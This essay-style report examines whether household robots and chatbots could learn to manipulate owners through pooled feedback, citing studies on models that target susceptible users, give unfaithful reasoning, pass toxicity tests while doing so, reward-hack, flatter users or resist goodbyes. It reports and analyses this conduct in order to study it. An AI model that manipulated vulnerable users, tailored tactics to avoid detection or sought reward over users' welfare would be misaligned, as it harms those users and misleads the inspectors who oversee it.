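When p is 2%, using the tactic on everyone is worthwhile only if g is more than 49 times l. If g and l are equal, the model needs evidence that raises p above 50%. Two independent clues would be enough if each were just over seven times as common among susceptible users as among others. A language model can pick up such clues from one or two messages, without any ratings from that user.

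The clues don't have to mention gullibility. Williams and colleagues tried several other versions with equal numbers of both kinds of user:

- When the only difference in the notes was a favourite colour, red for susceptible users and blue for the others, the model learned to use it.
- When there were no notes and the opening messages gave little away, the model struggled with one reply but had no trouble with two.
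- When both kinds of user opened with identical messages, the model had to find out during the conversation. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with susceptible users, and in 20% of those with the others.

The model learned harmful behaviour faster from favourite colours than from notes about gullibility. The researchers suggest that its safety training may have made it more careful with users it was told were gullible, which would leave fewer harmful replies for training to reinforce. If so, the prior can also hinder manipulation, but only where a person's vulnerability is obvious.

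Personal information mattered much more in this study than in the political one, because Williams and colleagues divided their users into groups that wanted opposite things. If a few families reward a trick that most dislike, a shared model could keep using it on those few. If the woman resembles them, her robot could use the trick on her in its first week.

Targeting susceptible users also makes the manipulation hard to detect. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. An inspector who tested a household robot with a typical user could miss the problem too. The researchers tried extra safety training and an AI judge that removed bad examples. These safeguards worked only partly and sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

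The model's written reasoning was also unreliable. When Williams and colleagues asked it to reason before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one test, according to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain a drug would kill the user, yet the model advised against the drug in only one of 20 attempts. The model had not been trained with such reasoning, so these justifications may not have caused the advice. If a robot frightens the woman, it makes little difference to her whether it writes "this will keep her safe" in its log.

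### What the simulation leaves open

The experiment shows how readily a model learns to exploit flawed feedback, but not how often people give such feedback, because the researchers wrote the flaws into the simulation. For example, they instructed the simulated gamblers to want encouragement and had users in the advice setting enjoy the harmful activity if they tried it. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic, as is a booking tool that always fails. They also told the booking chatbot in its instructions that users would not know about an error unless it mentioned one, which came close to suggesting the lie.

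Most of the learned behaviour also paid off within one or two replies. When Williams and colleagues trained over up to ten steps, they saw no significant increase in harm compared with one or two. They attribute this to unstable training and expect better methods to produce longer strategies. Until someone shows that, the experiment supports concern about the false stove alarm much more than about the scissors habit, which takes months to raise engagement.

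Llama and the Gemma-2 models learned from many simulated people at once. Williams and colleagues predict that the effects would get worse if each user had a separately tuned model, but they did not test this. One reason to doubt the prediction is that such a model would have very little data. Suppose 10,000 homes share a model, 2% of them reward a certain trick, and each of those 200 homes supplies ten relevant signals a day. The shared model would receive 2,000 signals a day, while a model tuned to just one of those homes would receive ten and learn about the trick 200 times more slowly.

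However, a private model wouldn't need to identify which kind of user it was talking to, and complaints from the other 9,800 homes wouldn't discourage the trick. A robot maker could also start each private model from the shared one, so that it could already perform the trick and needed local feedback only to learn whether this household rewards it. The prediction seems most convincing for that combination. Scarce feedback would still cause a substantial delay for a robot that learned from one home alone.

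### Chai's longer chats

Companies have trained chatbots on real users' behaviour for years. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes an early example from Chai, an app where people talk to chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. Chai's language model, GPT-J, is tiny by current standards, but few companies have published as much detail about how engagement grew with data.

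Chai trained a reward model to predict whether a user would keep talking after a given reply. The chatbot, which Chai did not retrain, drafted four replies and sent the one with the highest score. The software labeled the training data at no cost by marking the last reply before a user stopped writing as a failure and the earlier ones as successes.

Chai trained reward models on between 62,000 and 24 million replies. Each tenfold increase in data raised the gain in average chat length by about 11 percentage points, and the full data set made chats about 50% longer. Part of that 50% came from letting the reward model see more of the conversation. On the fitted line, the gain falls to zero at about 26,000 replies. A robot that collected ten labels a day would need seven years to collect that many, but one that scored 100 remarks a day by whether the woman answered would need less than nine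 months. This estimate extends the line below the smallest data set that Chai tested, and replies from one person carry less information than replies from thousands. Still, it suggests that one household's feedback is scarce mainly when the robot has to wait for explicit praise.

Chai also compared three reward models over 30 days. "Retention" in the table is the share of new users still using the app on day 30. Both columns show the change relative to a chatbot without a reward model.

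| What the reward model predicted | Chat length | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The first reward model produced the longest chats but kept the fewest users, so even a company that cares only about engagement can choose the wrong proxy for it. Irvine and colleagues do not report how the chatbot kept people talking or whether users were glad it did. People may have stayed because the replies were better. The results therefore show that pooled feedback increases engagement, but not that Chai's chatbot became manipulative.

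### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

ChatGPT provides more direct evidence of harm. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to its model GPT-4o that made the chatbot noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

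OpenAI trained GPT-4o on several reward signals, including measures of whether answers were correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the company's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also found that the chatbot's memory of a user made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so in general.

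OpenAI did not publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs-up signal, so it is unclear how much of the change came from user approval. Still, as in the simulations, approval rewarded replies that harmed some users, and the usual checks missed the problem. The model did well on automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the company released the update because of the favourable user data. None of its release tests measured sycophancy.

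In its first public statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In this case, delay may have hidden a penalty, since people can regret an impulsive decision weeks after giving a response a thumbs-up.

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If one in a thousand rated one reply each week, ChatGPT would collect 500,000 ratings a week. The kitchen robot, at ten ratings a day, would need 137 years to collect as many. But a robot maker that builds on a model trained this way gets the resulting habits without collecting any ratings.

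### Models that arrive ready to please a grader

A model might also bring a more general habit from its training: working out what its grader wants and then doing it, which researchers call reward-seeking. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes this from reward hacking, which is getting a high reward through actions the designers did not intend. A program can do either without the other. A robot that raises false alarms only because training reinforced them is reward hacking. A robot that reasons that a false warning would earn thanks, but keeps quiet because the woman might check the stove, is reward-seeking and still behaves properly.

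A reward-seeking robot could avoid the brake almost entirely. If it believed that thanks counted towards its score, it could infer from its general knowledge of people that frightening the woman would earn thanks, without needing months of feedback to learn this.

Researchers have difficulty telling a reward-seeking model from one that aims to help. A robot that learns its grader likes cheerful remarks may become more cheerful to get a better grade, or because it has inferred that families like cheerfulness too. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a way to separate the two explanations. The researchers train a model on artificial documents which state, for example, that the grader prefers one style and users prefer the opposite, and then measure which preference the model's behaviour follows.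 They tested versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training, and the later versions followed the grader's preference more.

The researchers also trained an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to exploit flaws in its reward. Apollo Research reports that the model's average shift towards the grader's preferences rose from 33% to 86%. But vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, did not find the effect when repeating the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning.

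Differences in training might explain why some models become reward-seeking and others don't. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The paper predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking.

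Suppose a model practises 1,000 kinds of task 100 times each. A trick that works on only one kind can earn reward at most 100 times, while a habit of asking what the grader wants can earn it up to 100,000 times. The general habit can therefore start out much rarer and still become dominant. *Physics of RL* finds this pattern in a toy model, where enough variety of tasks lets reward-seeking dominate even from a very low starting probability. The lower that probability, the more variety is needed, and the boundary is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot.

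One kitchen is a narrow training environment, so by this reasoning a robot that learned only there would be unlikely to become reward-seeking. But the developer of the robot's language model will probably have trained the model on a huge variety of graded tasks before any robot maker installs it.

Developers can also use earlier training to protect people. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model with reinforcement learning that included a small share of realistic conversations rewarding traits such as truthfulness and concern for people's well-being. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that the model improved on 44 of 53 tests, including tests of deception and sycophancy, and that later harmful training eroded these traits less than it otherwise would have. If such traits last, scarce feedback helps preserve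 them, because one household's occasional thanks for a false alarm would have to undo much more training. Nobody has yet shown that the traits would survive years of such feedback.

A habit learned on graded tasks also might not show up in a kitchen. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment from August 2026 in which Anthropic trained a version of its Claude model on the worst flawed tasks it could find. The model cheated freely on graded tasks but behaved as well as the ordinary version elsewhere, unless the researchers told it that it would be graded and made a grader clearly visible. A robot that chats with the woman while it wipes the worktops may see nothing that resembles a grader, unless its screen asks her for a star rating after every conversation.

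## Companion apps and AI toys that resist goodbyes

A chatbot has no feedback from a new user. If it already tries to stop that person from leaving, the tactic must have come from outside the household, so scarce feedback there could not have prevented it. The best-documented examples are companion apps, which offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner, and some talking toys have done the same.

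### Goodbyes in new conversations

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six popular companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. The language model GPT-4o played the user. After four exchanges of small talk, it sent a ready-made farewell such as "I think I'll log off now", and the researchers recorded the reply. They repeated this 200 times per app, with a new account or a fresh conversation each time so that nothing carried over from earlier chats. Two of the researchers then checked the replies for six tactics, such as making the user feel guilty or ignoring the farewell.

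In the study, 59% of PolyBuzz's replies were judged manipulative, compared with 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.ai's and 13.5% of Chai's. The sixth app, Flourish, gave no manipulative replies. It is a wellness app from a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. The study's headline figure of 37.4% excludes Flourish, and including it lowers the share to 31%.

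No human was trying to leave any of these conversations, but real users do say goodbye. In logs from three chatbots, between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations contained a farewell, and more than half of the longest ones did. A larger doubt is what counts as manipulation, since the most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon, which a polite host might also do.

### How long people stayed

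To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 US adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4. Each person then sent a farewell and received either a friendly goodbye or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended with one of the manipulative replies or a neutral one, and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

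| Reply to the farewell | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Further messages | Time stayed | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | – | 0.2 | 16 seconds | 46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 1.0 | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 21% | 0.9 | 42 seconds | 70 |
| Demands an answer | 20% | 1.5 | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 16% | 3.6 | 98 seconds | 43 |
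| Grabs the user's arm, in words | 13% | 1.6 | 63 seconds | 74 |

All five replies kept people chatting longer than the ordinary goodbye did. Promising one more thing worked best, partly because people had to write back to find out what it was. It also didn't measurably hurt the app's reputation, so a company that tracked only complaints and cancellations would have no reason to remove it.

Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, and anger explained some of the extra messages after all five replies. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 conversations in which people had written again after a manipulative reply. In 75% of them the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they answered politely, as if to spare the chatbot's feelings. The replies come close to manipulation as defined here, since they raised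 engagement among people who were still trying to leave.

The tactic also works after very little conversation. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the promise of one more thing worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

A kitchen robot that started with the apps' habits would also learn faster from its own household. The "one more thing" reply made up about 58 of the 1,000 replies from the five apps, and its effect size on further messages was 1.31. By the formula for rare strategies, a robot that used the reply this often would need about 85 goodbyes to learn that it works, or less than three months at one a night. If it used the reply in only one goodbye in a thousand, it would need almost 13 years. The effect would probably be smaller in a real home, though, because each participant saw the trick only once, while the woman would hear it repeatedly and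 soon notice that the robot never had anything worthwhile to add.

### What toys said to testers

The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tests toys every year before Christmas. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) describes its first tests of toys with AI chatbots. The group bought four, but one could not hold an internet connection. The other three were Miko 3, a small wheeled robot with a face on a screen; Grok, a stuffed rocket from Curio; and Kumma, a teddy bear from FoloToy.

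Miko 3 resisted goodbyes most. When a tester asked whether he could go, the robot showed a scared face, shook its body and suggested another activity. When asked how it would feel if he left, it said it would be very sad. Grok once answered a goodbye with "Oh, no. Bummer. How about we do something fun together instead?" At other times, both toys gave neutral goodbyes. Kumma told a departing tester that leaving was fine and that it would be there whenever he wanted to talk.

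When a tester told Miko 3 that he wanted to play with his friends, the robot started a nursery-rhyme video. Murray and colleagues could not tell whether the maker intended this to hold a child's attention. The video may have been a mistake, since the robot also misheard its own name as the title of a video game and could have taken "play" as a command.

Miko 3 can't have learned its reactions from the testers, because it kept almost nothing from one prompt to the next. A tester told it that his favourite colour was blue, then asked what his favourite colour was, and it could not tell him. Murray and colleagues present their quotations as a sample and give no counts, so their tests show that the toys can react this way, but not how often they do.

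Children playing at home may encounter the behaviour less often than testers who look for it. In March 2026, researchers at the University of Cambridge published a study of children and parents playing with Gabbo, another Curio toy. According to an article reposted by SoylentNews, none of the participants encountered resistance when they wanted to stop.

Miko has since changed its robot. In February 2026, two US senators wrote to the company about the robot's shaking and disappointed replies. The letter, published by Senator Blackburn's office (2026), quotes Miko's earlier assurance that its robots recognize "explicit stop commands and session termination cues", and asks what the company had done about the problem. KERO's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* reports that by November, when PIRG tested seven toys for its next report, Miko's robot was no longer clingy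 and parents could switch the chatbot off. In Denver7's *Are AI toys safe for kids?*, the director of PIRG's Colorado branch says that testers could still get some toys to cling when a child wanted to leave, but he does not name the toys. Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons* reports that New York has passed a five-year ban on selling toys with AI chatbots, and California a four-year moratorium.

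### Three possible causes

De Freitas and colleagues leave open where the apps' behaviour came from. It may be imitation. People in novels, films and online chats often protest when somebody leaves, and "Leaving already?" is a stock phrase. A language model playing an affectionate friend may say it simply because such a friend would, in which case the tactic comes entirely from the model's prior.

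The maker's instructions could also cause a companion to resist goodbyes. The maker might tell the model to keep the conversation going, or only to be a child's best friend, and the model might then do the rest by imitating how such a friend talks. Miko 3 came with a card that called the child "best buddy", and it gave out virtual gems for daily use, so its maker clearly designed it to encourage attachment and repeated use. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), which covers Miko 3 and two other toys, lists remembering conversations and using the child's name among the features that build a bond. On Character.ai, where users create the characters, a user may have written the instructions instead of the company.

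The remaining explanation is that training on engagement reinforced clinging because it kept other users from leaving. Chai trained its reward model on engagement.

The app study contains some evidence against heavy training of this kind. A system optimized to keep people talking after a farewell should favour the tactic that does so best, but that tactic, the "one more thing" reply, made up only 16% of the manipulative replies. The two most common tactics kept people for the shortest time. Chai's replies were also the least manipulative of the five apps', although its reward model should have favoured hooks. This pattern looks more like imitation than optimization. The evidence is only suggestive, because the experiment tested a single wording of each tactic, the companies may train for return visits rather than longer goodbyes, and Chai may have changed its methods since describing them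 in 2023.

All these models have presumably read about people parting, so imitation alone can't explain why the rates ran from zero to 59%. Some difference between the apps must raise or lower the rate. Flourish shows that a companion can let people go, but we don't know which of its makers' choices achieved this. Miko's improvement doesn't show what caused the clinging either, because an instruction to say goodbye nicely could suppress it whether it came from imitation, an earlier instruction or training.

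### What would settle it

A company could investigate why its chatbot resists goodbyes by testing four versions, with and without the engagement training and with and without its instructions. If the version with neither still resisted goodbyes, imitation would be enough to explain the behaviour. If only the versions with instructions did so, the company could fix the problem by rewriting the instructions. If the resistance grew with each round of engagement training, the cause would be feedback pooled across users, and the behaviour would probably get worse as the product gained users. Sending each version 200 goodbyes, as De Freitas and colleagues did with each app, would be enough to reliably detect a difference of about 13 percentage points between versions if the typical rate is around 30%.

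Outsiders can do only parts of this. Kumma is the easiest product to test because its owner can replace the default model, GPT-4o, with another. If the bear's goodbyes changed with the model while FoloToy's instructions stayed the same, the difference would have to come from the models. Testers still couldn't tell whether imitation or engagement training was responsible, because either could have shaped a model before FoloToy installed it. For the Alilo bunny, whose box names GPT-4o-mini, testers could simply tell that model to act as a friendly toy, then compare its goodbyes with the bunny's.

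Even which model the Miko Mini uses is uncertain. Miko's engineers told WSB-TV (*‘Would you like to learn how matches works?’*) that the company had designed the toy's model from scratch, but Murray and colleagues found a page on Miko's website that said the toy ran on "GPT". The senators asked Miko which models it used. For the companion apps, outsiders would need the instructions and the training history, which the companies do not disclose. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026) finds a general lack of independent, verifiable safety testing for commercial chatbots.

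With any of the three causes, a new owner gets a robot that resists goodbyes on the first evening, but how it behaves later would depend on the cause. If the robot merely imitates human goodbyes, succeeding in delaying the owner shouldn't make it resist harder, unless something also rewards it for longer conversations.

### Changing tactics without retraining

The apps and Miko 3 could not adapt to the person they were talking to, because they began each conversation with little or no memory of earlier ones. A household robot with a memory could adapt through what it keeps in context. It might note on Monday that the woman stayed up another ten minutes when it mentioned her sister, and mention the sister again on Tuesday as she gets up to go.

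Pan, Jones and colleagues described the danger in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024). In one example, a language model writes Twitter posts to increase engagement and is shown how its earlier posts performed. It then writes more controversial posts, which raise engagement but are also more toxic. The optimization happens entirely through the text the model reads, so a developer who checked only the trained weights would find no change.

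A model that already has information about which tactics tend to work needs very few reactions to choose among them. Suppose that in one home out of ten, people stay four times out of five when the robot promises one more thing, while in the other homes they stay only one time in five. Each time the woman stays, the odds that hers is one of the susceptible homes quadruple. They start at 1 to 9 and reach 64 to 9, a probability of 88%, after she stays three evenings in a row. A language model does not calculate odds this way and may give too much weight to a single evening. That makes its conclusions less reliable, but the robot could also change its behaviour after even fewer reactions.

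Most research on memory has looked at sycophancy, not goodbyes. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) tested models with context from real users. Memory profiles, which are a model's summaries of information about a user, were often associated with more agreement. Models also mirrored a user's views more when the context contained more information about that user. But memory profiles did not make Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic, perhaps because it is bad at compiling them, and user context did not increase sycophancy in GPT 5.1.

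A model may agree more with a person because it knows them, but a long friendly conversation with anybody might have the same effect. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) tests this with invented users, giving models either the right profile or somebody else's, along with a history of either personal or purely analytical conversation. If personal chat alone makes a model more agreeable, a household robot could become sycophantic without storing any facts about its owner.

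A robot with memory can also be sycophantic about what it remembers. *OP-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for chatbots with memory, includes cases that check whether the model plays along when the user refers to something that isn't in its records. In the kitchen, the woman might say she told the robot this morning that she had taken her tablets. If the robot has no record of that conversation but agrees just to please her, she could miss a dose.

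These studies show models adjusting to what a person thinks, not trying to keep that person talking. A model tries to prolong conversations only if something makes that its aim, as the instruction to increase engagement did for the model on Twitter. In Google DeepMind's five-day study, memory made no measurable difference to how fast people grew close to a chatbot, but the researchers had not asked the chatbot to prolong conversations, so the study provides little evidence about products that aim to do so.

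Among the toys PIRG tested in 2026, GoLabs' AI Panda had a longer-term memory and could resume a conversation a month later. KERO reports that its safeguards against sexual content weakened after 30 to 40 minutes of persistent questioning, and that turning the toy off and on did not restore them. An older sibling's conversation could therefore affect what the panda later says to a younger child. Nobody reported that the panda used its memory to resist goodbyes, but if it did, that behavior would persist in the same way. In principle, this kind of change is easy to undo if the maker gives owners a way to delete the toy's memory, whereas owners can't delete a habit stored in the model's weights.

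## Where today's home robots do their learning

Scarce and slow feedback's effect as a brake on manipulation depends on a household robot learning mainly from the people it lives with. Kiwi, the maths tutor, came fairly close to this, but the home robots that companies were building in 2026 learn most of their skills from other people's homes. At least one maker also adds what its robots learn in customers' homes to a model they all share.

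### Thirty unfamiliar homes

In September 2026, Figure, a robot maker in San Jose, California, tested how well its humanoid robot could do chores in homes where it had not been trained. The company rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to its chief executive (Adcock, 2026). The robot, running a new model called Helix 2.5, had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, fold towels and put them in a basket, or make a bed.

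Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes Figure's rules for testing its robot in 30 homes. The company had already trained the robot on these three chores, but in other places and with other toys, towels and bedding. It used one fixed model per chore in every home and did not choose the models based on their results there. A trial succeeded only if the robot finished the whole chore without a person having to step in for safety.

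Figure ran the same trials with a second model that had the same design and the same training on the chores. The only difference was that Helix 2.5 had first trained on Index, Figure's collection of videos of people doing everyday tasks. PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026) gives the number of successful trials.

| Chore | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
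| Tidying toys | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Making the bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

In its text, Figure gives the overall rate without Index as 9%, although the counts come to 8.3%. Scoring only whole chores also makes the gap look wider than counting individual toys would. If the robot had the same independent chance of putting away each of 14 toys, a 5% success rate would mean it put away about 81% of them, and a 40% rate about 94%. Even so, Index would have cut the number of toys left out by two-thirds.

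Figure trained its previous model, Helix 02, with data from the places where the robot would work. According to Infobae, Helix 2.5 matched Helix 02's success rate on the same task with half as much task-specific data, none of it from the test homes. For these chores, data from other people's homes had replaced data from the customer's own home.

The robot still failed 44% of the time, and Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* notes that Figure itself does not consider general humanoid robotics solved. The robot therefore has plenty of room to earn more thanks honestly, by doing its tasks better.

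### Videos of other people's chores

Figure's *Project Go-Big* describes a robot that learned to walk through cluttered rooms on commands such as "go to the fridge." It was trained only on video filmed from people's own viewpoint, with no robot demonstrations of the task.

Index applies this idea on a much larger scale. Figure's *Introducing Index* says the company first tried to buy suitable data, but vendors could not supply enough volume or variety. The company then launched a phone app that pays people to film themselves at work or doing chores, and paid out $15 million in about four months. Each 1,000 hours of video covers 373 tasks in 116 environments.

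Fox (2026) reports in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* that by October more than 90,000 people were contributing to Index each week, together adding about 35 minutes of video every second. A robot filming its owner's kitchen day and night would need nearly six years to record what Index receives in one day.

Figure also discards clips that are too similar to ones it already has. A single household would soon produce few clips that Figure would keep, since its towels, bed and kitchen stay much the same.

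Helix 2.5 learns from the clips by predicting people's actions, so its training signal doesn't depend on whether anyone enjoys having the robot around. In a separate experiment, Figure trained four models on increasing portions of Index, the largest portion eight times the size of the smallest. Prediction error fell steadily each time the data doubled, and Figure used the models trained on less data to forecast the error of the one trained on the most almost exactly. The experiment measured prediction error, not whether robots finished chores, but the result gives Figure a good reason to collect data from as many homes as it can.

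### A robot with remote teachers

NEO, a soft-bodied humanoid from 1X, is meant to keep learning after delivery. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) listed it at $20,000, or $499 a month at a later date. It talks using a built-in language model and remembers past conversations, so it can adapt its responses to its owner over time.

Evidence from customers' homes is still scarce. 1X opened a factory in April that can build 10,000 robots a year, and reports that the first year's output sold out in five days (1X, 2026), though customers had paid only a refundable $200 deposit, according to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*. The first robots went to 1X's staff to try at home, and some US customers were due to receive theirs before the end of 2026.

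1X trains NEO to move before delivery, partly by reinforcement learning in simulation, where many copies can practise at once. In January 2026, the company also introduced a video-based "world model", which generates a short video of how a given task should look. The robot then turns the video into movements. Because the model has learned from a vast amount of internet video, NEO can attempt chores that nobody has shown it. SMARTmania reports that NEO still has trouble pouring and that planning five seconds of movement takes 12 seconds of computing.

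If NEO can't do a chore, its owner can book a session in which an expert employed by 1X steers the robot remotely with a virtual-reality headset. Each session improves the model that all the robots share. If 10,000 owners booked one session a week, the model would learn from about 520,000 sessions a year, only 52 of them from any one home. A robot might then seem to have learned ironing from its owner's habits when it had learned from sessions in thousands of other homes.

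1X's founder, Bernt Børnich, describes a kind of social contract in which people who buy NEO in 2026 expect to provide data from their homes. They can refuse, and 1X promises that the robot will still work. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes the company's assurance that it uses data from real-world tasks to build NEO's "base intelligence", but neither sells the data nor uses it to build a profile of the owner. This assurance protects privacy more than it limits what the robots can learn about people, because a shared model can learn that people thank it for false alarms without keeping a profile of any of them.

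### Learning from many kinds of robot

Physical Intelligence, which develops models for several kinds of robot, trains its π0.5 model on varied data to prepare it for new homes. This includes data from simpler robots with a single arm or no wheels, and pictures and text from the web. The model learns physical skills from some of the data, and learns from other parts which objects to pick up when cleaning a kitchen and where to put them.

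Physical Intelligence tested what each data source contributed by training versions of the model without that source. In tests that went beyond the training data, the full model followed instructions 94% of the time, compared with 80% without the web data and 33% without the data from stationary robots in many other homes. In tests closer to the training data, removing the web data made almost no difference, but removing the data from other homes still lowered the success rate from 83% to 57%. Mobile robots of the kind used in the tests supplied only about 400 hours of data.

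The company's later π*0.6 model also improves through practice on the job. It learns from robots' own attempts and from people's corrections, and its training favours completing the task quickly. Such a robot could learn a lot in one kitchen, but its training would not reward it for getting smiles or thanks.

The table summarizes where each system's knowledge comes from.

| System | Before entering a home | In the home | Pooled data | Main signal |
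|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helix 2.5 | Human movements and three chores | Nothing in the 30-home test | Videos from paid contributors | Predicting people's actions |
| NEO | Movement, from video and simulation; conversation, from a language model | Memories of conversations; chores taught by experts | Expert sessions and other data that owners share | Examples from experts; 1X has described the rest only in part |
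| π0.5 and π*0.6 | Skills from many robots, and general knowledge from the web | Nothing required for π0.5; practice for π*0.6 | Data from many robots and homes | Matching examples; for π*0.6, also completing tasks |

### Folding towels and handling people

A robot can learn to fold a towel without learning that people would thank it for a false stove alarm. Helix 2.5 is an especially clear example. Figure trained it from scratch on Index alone, whereas Helix 02 had started from a model trained on images and text. The model that moves the robot's hands was therefore not trained on novels or internet arguments, and has had little opportunity to learn how people flatter or frighten each other.

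A robot that talks to its owner also needs a language model, which comes with the habits that Williams and colleagues found so easy to reinforce. NEO has one built in, and Fox mentions that Figure's current robot has improved audio hardware for real-time speech. A household robot may therefore combine a model that has learned about objects such as towels with a very differently trained one that has learned about people. Figure's tests in 30 homes covered only what the first model had learned.

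The separation is less clear for the scissors. A robot that learned tidying from thousands of homes might put them where most people keep them, instead of where this woman does. She would then have to ask the robot for them, even though nobody had trained it to make her dependent. The robot would have this habit from the first day, and further training or a choice between software versions could reinforce it.

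Success at a chore also differs from engagement. Figure judged a folded towel by whether its corners lay within about an inch of each other, which an inspector can check without knowing what the owner thought of the robot. A robot trained for that result gains nothing by keeping the owner talking, and conversation might slow it down.

None of the three companies describes training its robots on engagement. But 1X did not explain in its launch announcement how it trained the language model NEO uses for conversation, or whether owners' reactions will change that model.

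A monthly fee gives a maker a reason to watch retention. At $499 a month, a NEO subscriber has to stay for more than three years to pay as much as someone who buys the robot outright. If a maker had 10,000 subscribers, keeping an extra 1% of them for a year would bring in about $600,000. Figure seems to be planning a similar model, since it calls Index groundwork for "ordering robots as a service".

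Customer retention could influence a robot even if no training run includes it, because the maker can keep whichever version loses the fewest customers. 1X says its factory lets it "quickly incorporate customer feedback into future iterations". This usually means fixing a weak gripper or a confusing menu. But if customers are less likely to cancel when the robot seems hurt that they might leave, the same process could preserve that behavior too.

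### What 10,000 homes can find in a day

Suppose a maker did train a shared model on thanks and complaints. At ten signals a day each, 10,000 homes would produce 100,000 signals daily. By the rule of thumb for A/B tests, detecting an effect of 0.02 takes 80,000 signals, which the 10,000 homes would supply in about 19 hours and a single home in 22 years.

Those figures assume that the robots use a false alarm in half of their openings. If they use it in only one opening out of a hundred, the pool needs about 2 million signals, which take 20 days to collect. A robot learning only from its own home would need more than 500 years. No household robot could therefore discover the trick by itself, but a maker that pools signals could discover it between two monthly updates, perhaps without noticing.

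Ten thousand homes is also a modest number. NEO's factory produces that many robots in a year, and 1X plans to be able to build more than 100,000 a year by the end of 2027.

The calculation still depends on the robots recording reactions in a usable form. A video of a towel landing in a basket is much easier to score than a user's tone of voice, and an expert's demonstration shows how to do a chore but not how the user felt about it afterwards. A maker could therefore have plenty of data on chores but very little on reactions, though it could fill that gap fairly cheaply by adding a thumbs-up button to the robot's app.

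### What opting out would preserve

An owner who refuses to share data keeps her conversations out of the training data, but her robot can still receive a model trained on other owners' conversations. According to Jang and colleagues, NEO "grows in abilities with every software update", and those updates could include a model trained on other people's thanks.

Pooled learning would slow if many owners refused to take part, but it could still be fast. If nine in ten of the 10,000 owners refused, the remaining 1,000 homes would still be enough to detect the effect of 0.02 in eight days. For detection to take a year, all but 22 of the 10,000 owners would have to refuse.

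This assumes that the trick works equally well everywhere. Suppose instead that its effect varies from home to home, with a spread of 0.2 around the average. The average across H homes is then uncertain by

0.2/√H

no matter how long the maker collects data. To detect an average effect of 0.02 reliably, this uncertainty must be no larger than 0.02/2.8, which requires at least 784 homes. If more than about 92% of owners refused, the maker could never reliably learn whether so weak a trick works in homes generally. For a trick with an average effect of 0.2, though, eight homes would be enough. Widespread refusal can therefore hide weak tricks from a maker but does little against strong ones.

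Refusing early also matters because 1X's *Privacy Policy* allows the company to transfer people's information to a new owner in a sale or bankruptcy, within the limits of law and contract. Conversations collected to improve reminders could then go to a company that wants to sell subscriptions.

Learning on the robot itself would keep feedback scarcer and slower, but companies can mean several things by keeping AI on the device. 1X gives NEO a powerful onboard computer so that it can perceive and make decisions without relying heavily on remote servers. The robot therefore runs a finished model at home, but that model could still have been trained on everybody's data. Federated learning also keeps recordings at home, but it doesn't make feedback scarce again because it combines model updates from many homes.

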